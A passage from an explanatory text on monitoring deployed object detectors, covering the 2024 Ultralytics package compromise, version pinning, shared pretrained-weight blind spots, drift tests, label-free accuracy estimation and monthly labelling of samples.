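Users of a shared tool also depend on the software that comes with it. In December 2024, an attacker added malicious code to the Python package for running Ultralytics' YOLO models. PyPI, the service that distributes Python packages, reported in its *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) that the attack affected versions 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46.

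For the first two versions, the attacker got into the automated process that builds the package, so Ultralytics' own system published the malicious code. In *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) examined the altered files and found that when a program loaded a YOLO model on an ordinary Linux machine or a recent Mac, the code downloaded and started software that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker.

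Ultralytics then published two clean versions, but the attacker used an old access token to upload two more malicious ones. Version 8.3.45 sent the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys, to a web address as soon as a program imported the package. Version 8.3.46 installed the mining software again, but only on Linux.

The four versions were available for more than 12 hours. Nobody knows how many people installed them, because the web address that received the stolen data recorded only the first 100 requests from each operating system. It reached that limit in 43 seconds for Linux and 70 seconds for Mac. Each computer sent two requests, so each limit represents about 50 computers. Nearly half of the requests still on record came from GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically, with nobody at the computer. Other programs,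 including add-ons for image generators, also install the package as a component, so some of their users may not have known that they had YOLO.

Schulz and colleagues found no sign that the attacker had changed any model weights, so a test of the detector's accuracy would probably have shown nothing wrong. People discovered the attack in other ways. One user noticed that the published package differed from the source code, and another saw their processor running at 100% (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*).

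PyPI recommends pinning the exact version and checksum of each package. A team that had pinned version 8.3.40 would not have installed the malicious code. Many teams don't do this. After an attack on LiteLLM, an unrelated package, PyPI (2026) estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version. With about 1,700 installations per minute, that would mean more than 100,000 downloads of a tampered release in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked it.

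Pinning also protects against legitimate updates that change a detector's output, such as the one that changed YOLO26's default head. But a pinned package doesn't receive security fixes, so the team has to schedule updates and repeat its accuracy tests after each one.

### Blind spots in common weights

Many detectors could also share a weakness without any attack. If thousands of teams start from the same COCO weights, and those weights respond poorly to people in wheelchairs, for example, many of the retrained detectors may miss the same people. Withdrawing the weights wouldn't fix the models that teams had already fine-tuned from them. Each team would also see only its own misses, and might blame them on its small dataset.

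The evidence for such shared blind spots is indirect. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 classifiers from the same weights, and these differed in how well they performed on images with altered contrast, so starting from the same weights doesn't make models fail identically. Models can also share a fault that comes from the data, such as the skin-cancer classifier's reliance on ink. Neither case shows how often separately retrained YOLO models miss the same objects because they started from the same weights.

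Researchers could measure this by running two such detectors on the same labelled images. If each misses 10% of people and the misses are independent, both will miss the same person 1% of the time. A joint miss rate of 6% would show that the errors overlap, but this could be because some people, such as those who are mostly hidden, are hard for any detector to find. Researchers would therefore also need to test a third detector with different pretraining. If it shared far fewer misses with the first two than they shared with each other, their common weights would be a likely cause of the overlap.

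Until someone has done this for a particular application, a second detector with the same COCO weights is a poor choice of backup.

### Testing whether the images have changed

A user without new labels can at least check whether incoming images still resemble those from the original test. Xu did this for driving cameras with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of images differ more than chance would explain.

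Images have too many pixels to compare directly, so Xu first used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that summarises each image with a few numbers that capture as much of the variation as possible. The test then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are images from the old set, b and b′ are images from the new one, and k is a similarity score that is high when two images have similar summaries. If nothing has changed, images are about as similar across the sets as within them, so the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the user can shuffle the images between the two sets many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the two sets differ at least as much as the original sets did.

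Xu compared 1,000 daytime training images with 1,000 night-time images and repeated the test 30 times. The average p-value was 0.03, below the usual limit of 0.05, so the test detected the shift. Xu then added artificial night images to the training set, using CycleGAN, a network that can make a daytime photograph look like night. The average p-value rose to 0.15, which is no longer significant.

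The detector's results show why this shouldn't be reassuring. The table gives the mAP50 that YOLOv5s models, trained by Xu on 40,000 real images, achieved on real night images.

| Real training images | Without artificial night images | With artificial night images |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 day | 31.8 | 37.9 |
| 35,000 day, 5,000 night | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| 20,000 day, 20,000 night | 45.5 | 45.7 |

The artificial images closed less than half of the gap between 31.8 and 45.5, even though the test no longer detected a significant difference. Replacing 5,000 day images with real night images closed more of it. A high p-value means only that the test found too little evidence of a difference, and this test was not very sensitive. Even for day and night road images, which look very different, the average p-value was only just below the significance threshold.

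With much larger samples, the same test would detect tiny changes that don't affect the detector. Even if nothing changes, a user who runs the test every week with a limit of 0.05 should expect two or three false alarms a year by chance (52 × 0.05 = 2.6). The new sample should come from many hours and days, not consecutive frames.

A significant result is therefore a reason to look at the images, not proof that the detector has become worse. The test also can't detect a concept shift, such as the tile manufacturer's stricter definition of a crack.

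### Confidence and agreement

Other methods use the model's output. One compares average confidence before and after the change:

predicted accuracy = validation accuracy − (average confidence on validation images − average confidence on new images)

If a classifier was right on 90% of the validation images and its average confidence has since fallen from 0.85 to 0.75, its predicted accuracy on the new images is 80%. A related method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), doesn't assume that confidence and accuracy fall by the same amount. The user finds the confidence threshold that 90% of the validation images exceed, to match the 90% accuracy. If only 70% of the new images exceed that threshold, the predicted accuracy is 70%.

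The third method counts how often several models trained for the same task agree on the new images, as with the copies of ResNet-50. Across many models, agreement often falls along with accuracy, so engineers can estimate a drop in accuracy from a drop in agreement.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten methods of this kind on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted and by actual accuracy and calculated the Spearman rank correlation:

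ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the method puts the models in the right order and −1 if it exactly reverses that order. Yu and colleagues counted a method as effective on a dataset if ρ was above 0.7. The table shows results for the three methods described above on seven of the datasets.

| Dataset and type of shift | Average confidence | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods out of 10 |
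|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, artificial damage | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| FMoW, satellite images from other years and regions | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam, new camera-trap locations | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| TerraInc, new camera-trap locations | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, tissue samples from other hospitals | −0.51 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
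| CheXpert, chest X-rays of one patient group | −0.75 | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods had mixed results on artificially damaged photographs, which earlier studies had mostly used to test them. Nine of the ten were effective on CIFAR-10-C, but only four were effective on ImageNet-C and two on TinyImageNet-C. None was effective on either set of camera-trap photographs, so an ecologist using a classifier at a new site can't rely on these methods. On both camera-trap sets, models that agreed more with others tended to be less accurate. This would be expected if many models made the same mistakes, but shared training images could explain those mistakes as well as shared pretraining could.

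High confidence can also hide an error that a model learned from its data. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, most of the blond people in the training set are women. Yu and colleagues note that classifiers trained on it tend to misclassify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. None of the ten methods was effective on this dataset.

The benchmark measures whether a method can rank many models on one dataset, which isn't quite what most users need. A farmer, for example, has one detector and wants to know whether it has become worse since last month. A method could rank all the models correctly and still overestimate the accuracy of each by 20 points.

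Yu and colleagues also tested only classifiers, which give one answer for every input. A detector's average confidence covers only the boxes it draws, so it can rise when the detector misses objects. Suppose a detector finds ten cows on a clear day, the six nearest with a confidence of 0.9 and the four furthest with 0.4, for an average of 0.7. In fog, the scores of the near cows fall to 0.8, and those of the distant cows fall below the threshold, so their boxes disappear. The average rises to 0.8, although the detector now misses four of the ten cows.

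Counting the boxes per image would reveal this change, but the count also falls when there are fewer cows in the field. Checking whether two detectors agree is also imperfect, because they still agree when both miss the same cow. MediaPipe users can track the share of landmarks with low visibility scores, which would have revealed the drop in reliability after the first six participants in the knee study.

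These signals take almost no effort to collect, so they are worth recording anyway. They are most useful for deciding which images a person should look at first, such as those on which two detectors disagree. But labelling only those images won't give a reliable estimate of overall accuracy, because they are harder than average.

### Labelling a small sample every month

The direct alternative is to label a few new images regularly and recalculate the accuracy. Suppose a detector found 90% of the objects in its original test. If a team labels 100 random objects each month, from separate scenes, and the detector still finds 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval is 83% to 94%. If it finds only 75, the interval is 66% to 82%, so the team can be fairly sure that something has changed. A fall from 90% to 85% wouldn't stand out in a single month. Combining three months of labels would give the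 team 300 objects and narrow the interval for a 90% result to between 86% and 93%.

Labeling 100 images a month takes little time. Ultralytics estimates half a day for 1,000 images, or about 15 seconds per image, which comes to 25 minutes a month. Crowded or unclear images take longer, and at a minute each, the work would take 1 hour and 40 minutes a month, or 20 hours a year. At $30 an hour, labeling would cost between about $150 and $600 a year. Medical images cost more because they need an expert, but even a doctor who spends two minutes per image would need only about 40 hours a year.

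The way the team draws and labels the sample matters more than its exact size. The images should come from random times and from all the cameras. Labellers shouldn't see the detector's boxes first, because they might overlook objects the detector missed. They should also follow the current labelling rules, so that the detector's score will fall if the definition of a crack has changed. None of the methods without labels could detect this change. After the team has calculated the month's score, it can add the images to the training set, since the next month's sample will supply new test images.

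Random sampling works poorly when objects are rare. If one frame in 1,000 shows a person, 100 random frames have a 90% chance (0.999^100) of containing nobody. The team can instead sample separately from the frames with and without detections, as in the camera-trap example. Checking the frames with detections shows what share of the alarms are correct, and checking the frames without them gives an upper limit on how much the detector misses.

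Even this can't measure how well a gun detector finds guns, because a school may go for years without one. The district would have to stage a test, for example by having someone carry a replica past the cameras when the building is empty and the police know about it. If the detector raised an alert on 90 of 100 passes, the district would have a rough detection rate for that replica, carried that way in that light. The test would also show where a person could hold a gun out of view of every camera, which is the reason Omnilert gave for the missed weapon in Nashville.
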